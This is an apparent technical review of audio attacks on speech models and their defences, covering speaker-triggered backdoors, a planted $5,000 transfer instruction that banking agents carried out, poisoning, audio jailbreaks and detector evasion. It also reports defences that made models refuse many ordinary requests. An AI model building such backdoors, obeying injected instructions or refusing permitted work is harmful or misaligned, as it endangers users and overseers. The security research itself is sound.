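| *Piggybacking on Perception*, angle test | No weights | Yes, from half a metre | Yes | 28% to 69% |

People in the room would hear the strong version of a task-control segment, while background noise might drown out a quieter one. *Muting Whisper* warns that low-level noise could contaminate a very faint segment. A muting segment also works most reliably at the very start of a recording, and an attacker in the room would rarely know exactly when the recording starts.

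Disguised speech avoids most of these problems, but only if the model follows spoken instructions. Whisper does not, so it would transcribe or translate the attacker's words. An attacker would still need an optimised sound to switch Whisper's task from across a room, and the known ways of making one require the target model's weights.

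## Can hidden task switches be trained into a model's weights?

Anyone who trains or fine-tunes a speech model can build hidden behaviour into its weights, and an innocent user can set it off with ordinary audio. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, made speech models misbehave when they heard one particular person. In the main test, their altered version of Whisper medium replaced the transcript for 90.2% of that person's recordings and 1.7% of other people's. They did not try a switch from transcription to translation, but they did make models add a command to the transcript, and a separate agent often carried out that command.

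### How a backdoor gets into a model

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until the input contains the trigger. The attacker might work for the company that supplies the model, or might publish a fine-tuned version for others to download. An attacker without access to the model can instead tamper with data that the victim uses to train it.

In *Hidden in Plain Sound*, Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta (2024) imagined a robotics laboratory that fine-tunes Whisper tiny on a downloaded collection of spoken commands. In a small share of the examples, they added an everyday sound, such as a car horn, to the recording and a robot command to the transcript. After fine-tuning, Whisper wrote the command about 90% of the time when the sound came before or after speech. The word error rate on ordinary speech changed by less than half a percentage point.

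Someone still has to make the trigger sound near the microphone, although a real car horn could also set off the backdoor by accident. When the trigger is the victim's own voice, the victim activates the backdoor just by speaking.

### One person's voice as the trigger

Krčo and colleagues assume an attacker who can fine-tune the weights and has public recordings of the target. The attacker cannot hear or change anything the target later says to the model. Training aims for this output:

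$$\text{output}(\mathbf{x})=\begin{cases}\pi(\mathbf{y}), & \text{if the speaker is }s^*\\ \mathbf{y}, & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here **x** is the recording, **y** is its correct transcript, *s*\* is the target and π is the attacker's change. The selective attacks on Qwen2-Audio also affected only some speakers, but they needed an added sound and did not change the model's weights.

A speech recogniser should write the same words whoever says them, so its training gives it little reason to separate one voice from another. The team therefore began by making speaker identity more prominent inside the model:

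$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{transcript}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{speaker}}$$

The first term penalises wrong transcripts, the second penalises mistakes about who is speaking, and λ sets the balance between them. In a second phase, the model learned to produce the attacker's output for the target speaker and normal transcripts for everyone else.

The first phase mainly made the backdoor harder to notice. With the same total amount of training, Whisper medium wrote the attacker's fixed phrase for 83.5% of the target's recordings after both phases and 84.9% after only the second. But the two-phase model had a lower word error rate on audiobooks (4.15% against 5.43%) and never wrote the phrase for other speakers, while the one-phase model did so 2.5% of the time.

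### How much speech the attacker needs

The main target was the actor Judi Dench. The team used two minutes of her real speech and 18 minutes from a voice clone, then tested the models on real recordings from other sessions. Without the clone, success on Whisper medium fell from 90.2% to 72.6%. Using four or six minutes of real speech instead of two raised success by at most one point, so a short public interview could be enough.

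The other four targets were also actors. The table gives the percentage of recordings for which each model output the attacker's phrase. Parakeet is a speech recogniser from NVIDIA, and the last four models are speech language models.

| Model | Judi Dench | Four other targets, average | People who were not the target, average for those four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | not reported | 25.9 | 0.0 |
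| Whisper medium | 90.2 | 59.8 | 0.2 |
| Whisper large | 99.5 | 86.8 | 0.9 |
| Parakeet | 97.0 | 61.9 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4 | 32.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4 | 20.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | not reported | 18.0 | 1.3 |
| Voxtral-Mini | not reported | 19.0 | 1.0 |

The headline figures therefore come from the easiest target. The speech language models were much harder to backdoor for the other four targets, and larger versions of Whisper were easier to backdoor than smaller ones. Results also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points for Dench on Whisper medium, but an attacker could train several copies and publish the best one.

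Similar voices caused more false activations, which could expose the backdoor. When Naomi Watts was the target, Whisper medium wrote the phrase for 10.9% of recordings from the 16 most similar speakers, and ten of the 16 triggered the backdoor at least once.

The voice trigger usually still worked when sound quality was poor. The success rate for Dench fell from 90.2% to 81.4% with background noise and to 83.5% with moderate echo. Limiting the sound to telephone frequencies reduced the rate to 53.2%, though results varied greatly between training runs.

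### What an ordinary accuracy test would reveal

A developer who tests a downloaded model will probably not have the target's voice in the test set, so the only visible sign of the backdoor may be a general loss of accuracy. This table compares the word error rates of the original models with those of the versions with the Dench backdoor.

| Model | Audiobooks (%) | FLEURS sentences (%) | VoxPopuli, parliamentary speech (%) |
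|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 3.46 → 4.15 | 6.69 → 13.24 | 12.48 → 16.21 |
| Parakeet | 2.4 → 3.05 | 9.2 → 10.29 | 13.1 → 14.67 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 3.54 → 3.88 | 5.87 → 30.92 | 13.84 → 14.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 5.75 → 1.87 | 9.90 → 26.32 | 12.88 → 10.44 |

Parakeet would probably pass a developer's check. Whisper's error rate on FLEURS nearly doubled, but a developer would notice this only by comparing it with the original model's. Tampering would be easier to detect in the Qwen models, which wrote the attacker's phrase for 26.1% (3B) and 19.5% (7B) of the FLEURS recordings, although none of the recordings came from the target.

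However, a higher error rate is weak evidence of tampering. Krčo and colleagues did not compare the backdoored models with models fine-tuned in a similar way on clean data, so some of the lost accuracy may be a normal side effect of fine-tuning. The 7B model even improved on two of the three tests.

A universal segment leaves different evidence:

| | Universal segment | Speaker-activated backdoor |
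|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | The audio | The weights |
| When the attacker must act | When someone makes, edits or plays the audio | Once, before the victim installs the model |
| What the victim does | Submits audio that contains the segment | Speaks normally |
| What an accuracy test shows | Nothing, because the model is unaltered | Perhaps a higher error rate, and the backdoor itself only if the target or a similar voice is in the test |
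| What remains afterwards | A sound in the recording that an investigator could find | An ordinary recording and a faulty transcript |

### Why more tasks give a backdoor more to work with

A backdoor in a model that only transcribes can remove, replace or alter text, but in a model with several tasks it can also change one task and leave the rest working. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) studied a speech language model that transcribes speech and estimates the speaker's gender, age and emotion. They used a typewriter click as the trigger and attacked each task in a separate training run. With the model's default encoder, attack success rates ranged from 93.7% to 99.2%. A developer who tested only transcription could miss a backdoor in emotion recognition.

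For transcription, the click had to repeat throughout the recording because a single click could not change words far from it. A speaker's voice avoids this limit because it is present in every word.

Training can also hide a trigger that makes a model answer harmful requests. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in the Noise*, trained three speech language models to do this when the speech had a certain speed or emotion. Both triggers worked every time on their own benchmark, and without them the models still refused at least 97.9% of harmful requests. A change in volume worked only about 5% of the time.

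Krčo and colleagues tried two changes subtler than a fixed phrase. In one, Whisper medium reversed the meaning of the target's sentences by adding or removing a negation. This worked on 35.0% of the suitable recordings, but on only 12.6% without the speaker-identification phase. It also damaged ordinary transcription more than the fixed phrase did, raising the error rate on FLEURS to 19.7%.

In the other, the model transcribed the target's words and added an instruction to transfer $5,000. The team gave the transcript to an agent with simulated banking tools, as if the user had written it. Whisper medium inserted the instruction for 93.2% of the target's recordings. The agents then made the transfer in between 47.9% (Claude Haiku) and 82.3% (Claude Opus) of the transcripts tested. Multiplying the two stages gives a rough overall rate:

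$$0.932\times0.479\approx0.45\qquad 0.932\times0.823\approx0.77$$

About 45% to 77% of the target's recordings would therefore lead to a transfer. With Qwen2.5-Omni 3B as the transcriber, insertion was less frequent (77.4%), but GPT-4o acted on 94.8% of the altered transcripts. The abstract's figures, 96.9% for insertion and up to 87.5% for transfers, match none of the averages in the results.

In this test, a person could have read the added instruction before the agent acted on it. A speech language model that calls tools directly might leave no transcript to check, though the team did not test a backdoor in such a model.

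Fine-tuning also lets an attacker teach the model a new task, whereas a universal audio segment can only trigger a task that the model already performs. Training Whisper to translate one person's speech may be easier than training it to negate their sentences, because it can already translate.

### Catching the trigger in the audio

Defences that look for an added sound have little to detect when the trigger is a voice. Bartolini and colleagues used Silero, a speech detector, to remove everything except speech from the recording. This nearly stopped the finger-snap trigger, but in the worst case, a car horn after speech, the attack's success rate fell only from about 90% to 60%. When Lin and colleagues tried Silero, the average success rate fell from 88.7% to 1.3% for noise triggers but only from 100% to 83.3% for changes of speed. The filter would also keep a target's voice, because it is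 speech.

In *SpeechGuard*, Xin and Lv (2026) proposed masking the parts of the spectrogram that contain the trigger. They assume that the trigger is noise, mostly in different frequency bands from the speech. This assumption fails for a voice trigger, because the trigger and the speech are the same sound.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, make fewer assumptions. Their detector submits altered copies of each recording and checks whether the model's answer changes. Some triggers keep the answer unusually stable when another voice is mixed in, and others stop working after a little noise or echo. Across seven attacks, the detector rated a triggered recording more suspicious than a clean one 97.9% of the time. But they tested models that choose from a fixed set of answers, not models that write transcripts. Noise and echo had little effect on the voice backdoor, so the detector would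 have to catch it with the mixed-voice test, which nobody has tried on it.

Krčo and colleagues tested a more direct defence: disguising the speaker's voice before the model processes it. One method shifts the frequencies that make a voice distinctive, and the other regenerates the words in a different voice. On Whisper medium and Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, both methods cut the attack's success rate to 12.9% or less. An adaptive attacker who included disguised speech in the training data raised the rate back to between 52.6% and 99.1%. The team does not report how often these adapted models reacted to other people's disguised speech, so the models may have learned to recognise the disguise as well as the person.

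### Cleaning the weights

Further training on clean data was the most effective defence in *You Are the Trigger*, at least for Whisper. The table shows the percentage of the target's recordings that still set off the backdoor.

| Model and target | Before | After VoxPopuli | After celebrity speech without the target | After celebrity speech with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium, Dev Patel | 55.4 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
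| Whisper medium, Naomi Watts | 66.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Dev Patel | 41.8 | 19.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Naomi Watts | 50.9 | 45.7 | 30.2 | 0.0 |

For Whisper, the danger is therefore mostly in downloaded models that people deploy unmodified. For Qwen, only training on data that included the target speaker removed the backdoor completely, and a developer would not know whose voice to include.

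Backdoors can be even harder to remove from other multimodal models. In *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the backdoor was in the adapter between the encoder and the language model, and it still worked more than 80% of the time after 20 passes of training on clean data. Lin and colleagues blended a backdoored model's weights with clean ones. On Qwen2-Audio, this eliminated the noise and emotion triggers, but the speed trigger still worked 65% of the time. After the same treatment, Qwen2.5-Omni began to give irrelevant answers and refused at most 22% of harmful requests that had no trigger.

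A developer who controls the training data could instead look for tampered examples before training. One standard method sorts the model's internal representations of the examples into two groups, on the assumption that the tampered examples will form one of them. When Fortier and colleagues tried this, the groups mostly separated men from women. Sorting into four groups did isolate the tampered examples, but they arrived at four by trial and error, knowing which examples they had altered.

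A backdoor can also come from a reused component, because developers often build speech language models from parts that others have trained. Fortier and colleagues took the encoder from a backdoored model, kept it fixed and trained the rest of a new model on clean data. The transcription backdoor disappeared, but the emotion backdoor still worked 63.5% of the time.

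## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Several defences stop the attacks that researchers tried on them, but no published defence stops every kind of adversarial sound. Simple filters can almost undo the attack that mutes Whisper, while AudioHijack, which hides its changes in room echo, got past most of the checks that Chen and colleagues tried. All of these defences have drawbacks, such as extra transcription errors, refused requests, false alarms or delay. In most of the tests, the attacker knew nothing about the defence, so the defences would probably work less well against a determined attacker.

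### Filtering the sound

Whisper's input can contain frequencies up to 8,000 hertz, and people can understand speech without the highest of them. A low-pass filter, which weakens high frequencies, may therefore remove part of an attacker's sound and leave the words intact. Wong and Shen tested a Butterworth filter, which multiplies the strength of each frequency *f* by:

$$|H(f)|=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(f/f_c)^{2n}}}$$

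Here *f*<sub>c</sub> is the cut-off frequency, and *n* sets how sharply the filter weakens sound around it. Their test used *n* = 5. With that value and a cut-off of 7,000 hertz, a 4,000-hertz tone keeps 99.8% of its strength and an 8,000-hertz tone keeps 46%.

They used the English-only version of Whisper tiny and a segment that muted every test recording when there was no filter.

| Cut-off (hertz) | Recordings muted under attack (%) | Word error rate under attack (%) | Word error rate without attack (%) |
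|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 100 | 56.9 |
| 7,500 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 56.4 |
| 7,000 | 35.0 | 79.5 | 56.2 |
| 6,500 | 37.0 | 71.7 | 57.0 |
| 6,000 | 55.5 | 79.0 | 56.9 |
| 5,500 | 68.5 | 84.6 | 56.9 |
| 5,000 | 55.0 | 78.6 | 56.3 |

At the best setting, about two thirds of the recordings escaped muting, although their transcripts were still worse than usual. The filter had almost no effect on unattacked speech, but the error rate on that speech was already 57%, against about 36% in the study's other tests, so a small loss of accuracy would have been hard to see.

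More recordings stayed muted with a 5,000-hertz cut-off than with a 7,000-hertz one, even though the lower cut-off weakens high frequencies more. Removing high-frequency energy therefore can't fully explain why the filter works. Chance may also have played a part, since Wong and Shen ran most of their experiments once on small samples. They call the filter a potential defence that needs broader testing. Mu-law compression, a telephony method that stores sound with less precision, left every recording muted.

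*Beyond Waveform Robustness* compares defences more broadly, using Whisper small and English audiobooks. They include WaveGuard, which distorts the sound slightly, and AudioPure, which cleans it with a generative model. The last column shows the paper's own attack, which changes a numerical representation of the speech and then regenerates the voice, so there is no separate noise to remove.

| Defence | Word error rate, no attack (%) | Muting attack (%) | Regenerated speech (%) |
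|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 99.5 | 75.4 |
| Low-pass filter | 6.5 | 7.5 | 68.4 |
| WaveGuard | 6.8 | 7.6 | 57.0 |
| AudioPure | 6.2 | 6.8 | 70.9 |
| PVP Vote, a voting method | 4.8 | 79.5 | 78.6 |
| Adversarial training, four versions | 5.7–5.9 | 5.9–6.1 | 67.2–71.3 |

Seven of the eight defences brought the error rate under the muting attack close to normal. The three that process the sound also caused 30% to 42% more errors on ordinary speech. None of the defences did much against the regenerated speech, so a developer who tested only with muting segments would badly overestimate the protection.

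The Chinese results in the same paper are harder to trust. With AudioPure, the character error rate was 27.7% without an attack but 6.0% under the muting attack, and there is no obvious reason why an attack should improve a transcript.

The muting segments in this comparison were found using an undefended copy of Whisper small. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it, could apply the filter during the search and keep only segments that still work after filtering. *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) warned that attackers could concentrate their changes in the frequency range of human speech, where a filter cannot remove them without damaging the words.

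### Comparing the output before and after a distortion

A developer can also use distortion to detect an attack. Optimised sounds are often fragile, so a small distortion may change the model's output much more for an attacked recording than for an ordinary one.

Researchers often score such detectors by the area under the curve, which is the probability that the detector rates a random attacked recording as more suspicious than a random clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Chen and colleagues tested WaveGuard on AudioHijack with four kinds of distortion: filtering, resampling, rounding the samples more coarsely, and rebuilding the sound from a simple model of speech. All four scored below 0.6.

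WaveGuard's designers built it for speech recognition, where a program can count how many characters of the transcript change. A voice assistant can word the same answer in many ways, so Chen and colleagues compared the probabilities of the output tokens instead. They suggest that these probabilities vary too much to be a reliable signal, and that WaveGuard's distortions don't remove changes disguised as reverberation.

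Hiding some of the audio tokens from the model worked better. The detector measured how far the output probabilities moved:

$$D=\text{KL}(P\parallel P_m)+\text{KL}(P_m\parallel P)$$

*P* is the set of probabilities for the full recording, and *P*ₘ is the set with part of it hidden. The detector's area under the curve was 0.71 to 0.85, depending on how much of the recording the researchers hid. But when they set the alarm threshold to make the two error rates equal, the detector missed 21% to 36% of attacks and wrongly flagged the same share of clean recordings.

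### Warnings and self-review

Developers who cannot change a model can try to defend it through its prompt. Chen and colleagues added examples of normal and hijacked conversations to Voxtral-Mini's prompt to teach it to stay with the user's request. Attack success fell by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour, but by more for attacks that made the model give the user a phishing link or refuse to help.

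Another defence was to have the model check whether each response matched the user's request. This self-review caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal responses. It worked better on openly malicious responses, but hardly at all when the hijacked model output a claim that it couldn't hear the recording or couldn't help, since a model that hadn't been hijacked might produce the same response.

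A 4% false-alarm rate sounds low, but its effect depends on how rare attacks are. If a share π of all recordings contain an attack, the share of alarms that are genuine is:

$$\frac{\pi\times\text{detection rate}}{\pi\times\text{detection rate}+(1-\pi)\times\text{false-alarm rate}}$$

Suppose a service processes a million recordings and 100 of them contain an attack. Self-review would catch 28 of the attacks and miss the other 72. It would also wrongly flag 4% of the 999,900 harmless recordings, or about 40,000. Only about one in 1,400 flagged recordings would contain an attack, and a person who spent a minute checking each would need roughly 670 hours.

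For half the alarms to be genuine at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.003%. If attacks were more common, at one recording in a hundred, about 7% of the alarms would be genuine even at the original false-alarm rate.

A service could avoid the human labour by automatically blocking every flagged response, but users would then get no answer to 40,000 harmless requests.

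### Detecting a shift in attention

Because AudioHijack works partly by drawing the model's attention to the audio, Chen and colleagues also looked for that shift directly. For each layer of the model, and for each parallel attention calculation within it, they measured:

$$D_{\text{attention}}=W_{\text{audio}}-W_{\text{request}}$$

*W* is the attention that the response gives to the recording or to the user's request. A simple classifier, trained on the resulting list of differences after it was compressed to a few numbers, separated hijacked responses from normal ones. It caught 93% of the attacks (recall), and 98% of its alarms were genuine (precision).

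When the attacker adapted by pulling less strongly on the model's attention, the classifier's precision fell to 0.90 and its recall to 0.69, while the attack's success rate dropped by no more than ten percentage points. This was a mild adaptation, since the attacker only weakened one part of the original method. A more determined attacker could include the classifier in the search and look for sounds that it rates as normal.

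Precision also depends on the share of attacked recordings in the test. If the test contained equal numbers of attacked and clean recordings, the published figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 1.9%, or 7.7% against the adaptive attacker. In a million recordings containing 100 attacks, the detector would catch 93 attacks and raise about 19,000 false alarms. Against the adaptive attacker, it would catch 69 and raise about 77,000. The detector is much better than self-review, but still not accurate enough to block recordings by itself.

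This method also requires access to the model's internal calculations. A company that runs an open model has that access, but one that rents a model through an ordinary text or audio interface usually doesn't.

### Separating competing voices

When an attacker speaks over the user, the microphone picks up two voices, and a defence can compare them before the assistant acts. *Piggybacking on Perception* introduces such a defence, called CADV, short for cascaded audio decoupling and verification. It works in three steps:

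1. A neural network splits the recording into a main voice and a secondary track. The system ignores the second track if it is too quiet.
2. Another network converts each track into a vector that represents the speaker's voice, and the system compares the two vectors.
3. A speech recogniser transcribes the second track, to check whether it contains meaningful words and not just laughter or an interjection.

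The comparison in the middle step uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and lower when they differ:

$$S=\frac{\mathbf{e}_1\cdot\mathbf{e}_2}{\lVert\mathbf{e}_1\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{e}_2\rVert}$$

The system blocks the input only if the second track is loud enough, comes from a different speaker and contains meaningful words. The threshold for speaker similarity varies with the relative loudness of the tracks, because a faint voice gives a less reliable vector. Users don't have to register their voices, which suits a shared device.

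The team reports detection accuracy of up to 96%. Averaged over its ten ways of disguising a command, attack success fell from 49% to 14%, but the results varied:

| Disguise | Attack success without CADV (%) | Attack success with CADV (%) |
|---|---|---|
| High frequency | 70.6 | 2.3 |
| Noise texture | 49.0 | 6.2 |
| Dialect | 56.2 | 18.8 |
| Changed speed | 42.3 | 20.4 |
| Pulse | 75.5 | 25.1 |
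| Foreign language | 72.4 | 29.0 |
| DolphinAttack | 81.6 | 34.0 |

The paper describes detection of DolphinAttack as especially good, which is hard to reconcile with the last row. If 34% of these attacks still succeeded, CADV can't have blocked more than 66% of them.

CADV did better than two defences that only added text to the prompt. Those defences have the model process the mixed voices and rely on it to select which one to follow.

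The cost appears when other people are talking. The team combined ordinary requests with recorded background noise and counted how often CADV wrongly blocked the user, using 200 requests for each setting:

| Background | Ordinary requests blocked (%) |
|---|---|
| Station | 0.0 |
| Street traffic | 0.5 |
| Bus | 1.0 |
| Park | 1.5 |
| Cafeteria | 14.0 |
| Office meeting | 35.0 |

In a meeting, CADV would therefore interrupt about one request in three. The team suggests asking the user to confirm the request instead of blocking it, but acknowledges that this would still be a burden. People who have to confirm so many requests may also start to agree without listening.

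An attacker who replayed or cloned the user's voice could make the two tracks sound like the same speaker. The team leaves such attacks, and the method's delay and energy use on a phone, to future research. CADV is also unlikely to detect a muting segment or AudioHijack, since neither needs a second person's voice.

### How protection affects ordinary users

A defence can look effective because it makes a model refuse more requests of every kind. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, measured this effect for two defences on ten open models. The first, VoiceShield, is a separate classifier, built on Whisper, that checks the audio before the model answers. The second is a system prompt that tells the model to be careful.

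The researchers turned 100 harmful and 100 ordinary written requests into synthetic speech. Attack success is averaged over six versions of the harmful requests, one plain and five with different kinds of jailbreak. The last column shows how many of the 200 plain requests all ten models answered.

| Defence | Attack success (%) | Ordinary requests refused (%) | Requests answered by all ten models |
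|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 17.1 | 23 |
| VoiceShield | 16.5 | 30.7 | 14 |
| Defensive prompt | 6.4 | 46.1 | 2 |

The defensive prompt prevented about three quarters of the attacks that had succeeded without it, but it also made the models refuse nearly half of the ordinary requests. VoiceShield refused fewer ordinary requests but offered much less protection. It stopped nearly all the jailbreaks that stated a harmful aim openly, but barely affected an attack that repeated each request in up to 20 different voices and speaking styles. That attack succeeded 45.8% of the time without a defence, 44.1% with VoiceShield and 9.8% with the defensive prompt.

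Delay was a smaller problem. VoiceShield's check took 0.14 seconds but sometimes saved time, because blocked requests never reached the main model. The defensive prompt also reduced the average response time, mainly because refusals and answers became shorter. Feng and colleagues therefore caution against treating a faster system as more efficient.

These results don't show how well the same defences would handle audio prompt injection, where the hijacked action may look harmless. That harmless appearance may be why a prompt did little against AudioHijack when it helped a lot here, although the models and attacks also differed.

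The review tested synthetic speech on open models. It did not test attacks that use a model's weights to optimise a sound, or compare defences that retrain the model or alter its internal calculations. A developer might combine such defences with a lighter check.

### Running several recognisers

If an attack works on only one model, a second model will produce a different transcript, and the disagreement can reveal the attack. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a detector based on this idea with 99.88% accuracy. The detector relied on the fact that attacks at the time transferred poorly between models, and the paper warned that transferable attacks might follow.

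Some attacks now transfer between recognisers. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, speech altered using only Whisper small caused word error rates of 53% on Whisper large, 40% on a HuBERT recogniser and 42% on a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser. Jin and colleagues altered speech and confused four commercial services, though they note that making one small change work across different recognisers is "quite challenging".

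But to avoid this kind of detector, an attacker has to make the recognisers' wrong transcripts agree. Speech that produces different nonsense in each system would still raise an alarm. An attacker who wanted to substitute a chosen sentence would have to make every recogniser write that sentence.

An attacker can more easily make two recognisers agree by muting them, because empty transcripts always match. *Muting Whisper* found single audio segments that each muted two sizes of Whisper, so running two sizes side by side may offer little protection. Recognisers with different designs and training data would be a better choice. A service could also check for speech separately and treat an empty transcript as suspicious when someone is clearly talking.

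A second transcript need not be expensive. At Cloudflare's price for Whisper's turbo version, about a twentieth of a cent per minute, transcribing a million minutes of audio a second time would cost roughly $500. False alarms could cost more, since transcripts from different recognisers also differ on names, accented speech and noisy speech. Voice assistants' answers are harder to compare than transcripts, because two good answers to a question may share few words.

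### Training on attacked recordings

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns. At each step, software alters a recording to make the model fail, then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right answer anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(\mathbf{x}+\delta),\mathbf{y}\big)\Big]$$

The inner part finds the change δ, no larger than ε, that causes the greatest error *L* on recording **x**. The outer part finds weights θ that make this worst error as small as possible on average. Training takes longer because every step includes a small attack.

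Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, studied companies that fine-tune a public model and keep the result secret. The attacker has only the public model and makes faint changes to speech that spoil its transcripts. The researchers fine-tuned four models, including Whisper medium and turbo, for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. These are the average word error rates:

| Training | Without attack (%) | Under attack (%) |
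|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.4 | 92.6 |
| Standard adversarial training | 20.3 | 42.8 |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9 | 27.8 |

The top row shows that secret weights gave little protection. The attack transferred to the private models, even in tests with up to 1,000 hours of fine-tuning data. The study covers only attacks that spoil a transcript, so it doesn't show whether a precise attack such as AudioHijack would also still work after fine-tuning.

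TransferBreaker improves on standard adversarial training by concentrating on the changes this attacker is likely to use. Some of its training examples come from attacks on the public model, and others from attacks that work on both the public and private models. The training objective also penalises the private model when its internal representation of attacked speech is far from the public model's representation of the clean recording. Models trained this way make fewer errors than models given standard adversarial training, with or without an attack, but about 15% more errors on ordinary speech than normally fine-tuned models.

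The researchers then gave the attacker a full description of the defence. The attacker followed the same procedure with different data to build an imitation of the private model, and developed an adaptive attack on that imitation. Averaged over three models in two languages, TransferBreaker's error rate rose from 24% under the original attack to 43% under the adaptive one. A simpler version, trained only on attacks against the public model, did slightly better under the original attack (23%) but worse under the adaptive one (57%).

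### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Research on text models shows that testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers designed new attacks against 12 published defences and fully or substantially broke all of them. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that fixed tests leave out a real attacker's ability to read the response to a failed attempt and revise the next prompt.

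Audio research is only starting to test defences against such attackers. Chen and colleagues let the attacker adapt to their attention detector, and Nafez and colleagues let the attacker adapt to adversarial training. Both defences became much weaker but still gave some protection. There is no comparable test for the low-pass filter, CADV or the muting results in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*.

A useful test also measures the defence's drawbacks. For agents that can use tools, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes measuring the attacker's success, the share of useful work the agent still completes, the number of times the system asks the user for approval, and the added computation. CADV shows why tests should count approvals, and its results would have looked much better if the team had tested it only on streets and buses.

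Checks outside the model may hold up better than the model's own judgement. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker eventually defeated every defence that relied on a text model to protect itself, while a separate program that checked the output let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

### Defences against task control

No published study appears to have tested a defence built to stop sound from switching a speech model's task. Chen and colleagues also found no dedicated defence against audio prompt injection, so they adapted methods from text. The closest evidence on Whisper is the muting comparison, because similar searches produced the *Muting Whisper* segments and the task-switching ones. But the sound that made Whisper produce English for 98% of French recordings was eight times as long as the original muting segment and far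 louder, so it might still work against a filter that stops muting.

Adversarial training could teach the model to follow the task token even when a recording contains a task-control segment. The training data would pair such recordings with their correct French transcripts. Nobody has reported trying this, and an attacker might still defeat the retrained model by optimising a new segment on its weights.

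A second recogniser that can only transcribe seems especially promising here, because an added sound can trigger only tasks that a model can perform. If Whisper medium wrote English for a French recording and the second recogniser wrote French, software could detect the mismatch from the languages alone. The attacker would then have to disrupt the second recogniser as well, and could not do so by making it translate.

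A developer who never needs translation could go further and use only a recogniser that cannot translate. An attacker could then no longer trigger translation, but might still mute the model or spoil the transcript. If the service needs both tasks, the developer would have to run and maintain a separate model for each, losing the convenience of a multi-task model.

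## How should a developer test a speech model before deployment?

A developer should test the finished product, with its real prompt, settings and tools, because the harm depends on what the product does with the model's output. No official standard appears to describe such a test for speech models. The procedure here combines methods from the published experiments with reasoned advice:

1. List every task the model can perform, including unused ones.
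2. List who can alter each input.
3. State the harm if the task changes.
4. Choose the tests.
5. Set a release threshold.
6. Retest after each change to the model or prompt.

A call centre whose staff speak to customers in French might use a speech model to transcribe each call. The transcript goes to an agent, a language model that can look up an account, change an address, email a document or issue a refund. The developer might choose Whisper medium, which Raina and Gales switched from French transcription to English translation.

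### List every task the model can perform

The call centre needs only French transcription, but Whisper medium can also translate French into English, and an attacker could trigger that translation.

The team should try each task on some recordings and note how well the model performs it, because documentation is an unreliable guide to a model's abilities. For example, Whisper's turbo version has failed at translation, and Whisper can write Chinese without having been trained to.

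The team cannot list every task a speech language model might perform, because a text prompt can ask for almost anything. It can instead group tasks by what reaches the agent, such as text in another language, an answer in place of a transcript, or a summary that omits part of the call. The team should also list the agent's tools, including any that came with the software and serve no purpose in the call centre.

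### List who can alter each input

In the call centre, more people can affect the model than the developer might expect:

- **The caller's audio.** The caller controls it, and so does anyone speaking or playing sound nearby. A caller who uses internet telephony can insert a sound digitally, with no loudspeaker.
- **The greeting and hold music.** If these are part of the recording, whoever supplies or edits the files can affect every call. A greeting also comes at the start, where muting segments work most reliably.
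- **The language and task settings.** Only the developer controls these if the software sets them to French and transcription. If Whisper has to detect the language, the sound influences that choice.
- **Keyword hints.** If the software fills these from customer records, customers can influence them through the names they enter.
- **The weights.** Anyone who altered the downloaded copy could have planted a backdoor.

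The team should also note what each of these people could know about the system. The main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The worst case is realistic for this call centre because anyone can download Whisper medium and use it to prepare a sound before calling.

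### State the harm before choosing the tests

The same guide groups the effects of planted instructions into loss of availability, loss of integrity and loss of privacy. These categories also suit the other audio attacks:

- Muting makes the transcript unavailable. A customer's complaint or cancellation leaves no text, so the agent does nothing about it.
- Switching to English damages the integrity of the record. The agent may still understand the request, but the record no longer contains the caller's own words, and a search for French complaint terms would miss it.
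- A planted instruction could breach privacy, for instance by making the agent email one customer's documents to somebody else.

The harm also depends on who the attacker is. Callers who mute their own calls mostly hurt themselves, unless they are making threats or trying to avoid fraud checks. A tampered greeting would hurt other people, who would not know why the service had failed.

An agent's permissions can matter more than the model's weaknesses. A planted instruction can do much less harm if the agent can only read the caller's own account than if the agent can pay refunds to any account. For each tool, the team should write down the worst single action the agent could take without approval.

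### Choose the tests

The team should run the same set of French calls through the first four tests below, so it can compare results call by call. The agent should have mock tools and fake accounts.

| Test | What the team sends | What the team counts |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | Ordinary calls | Empty transcripts, English text, other errors and false alarms |
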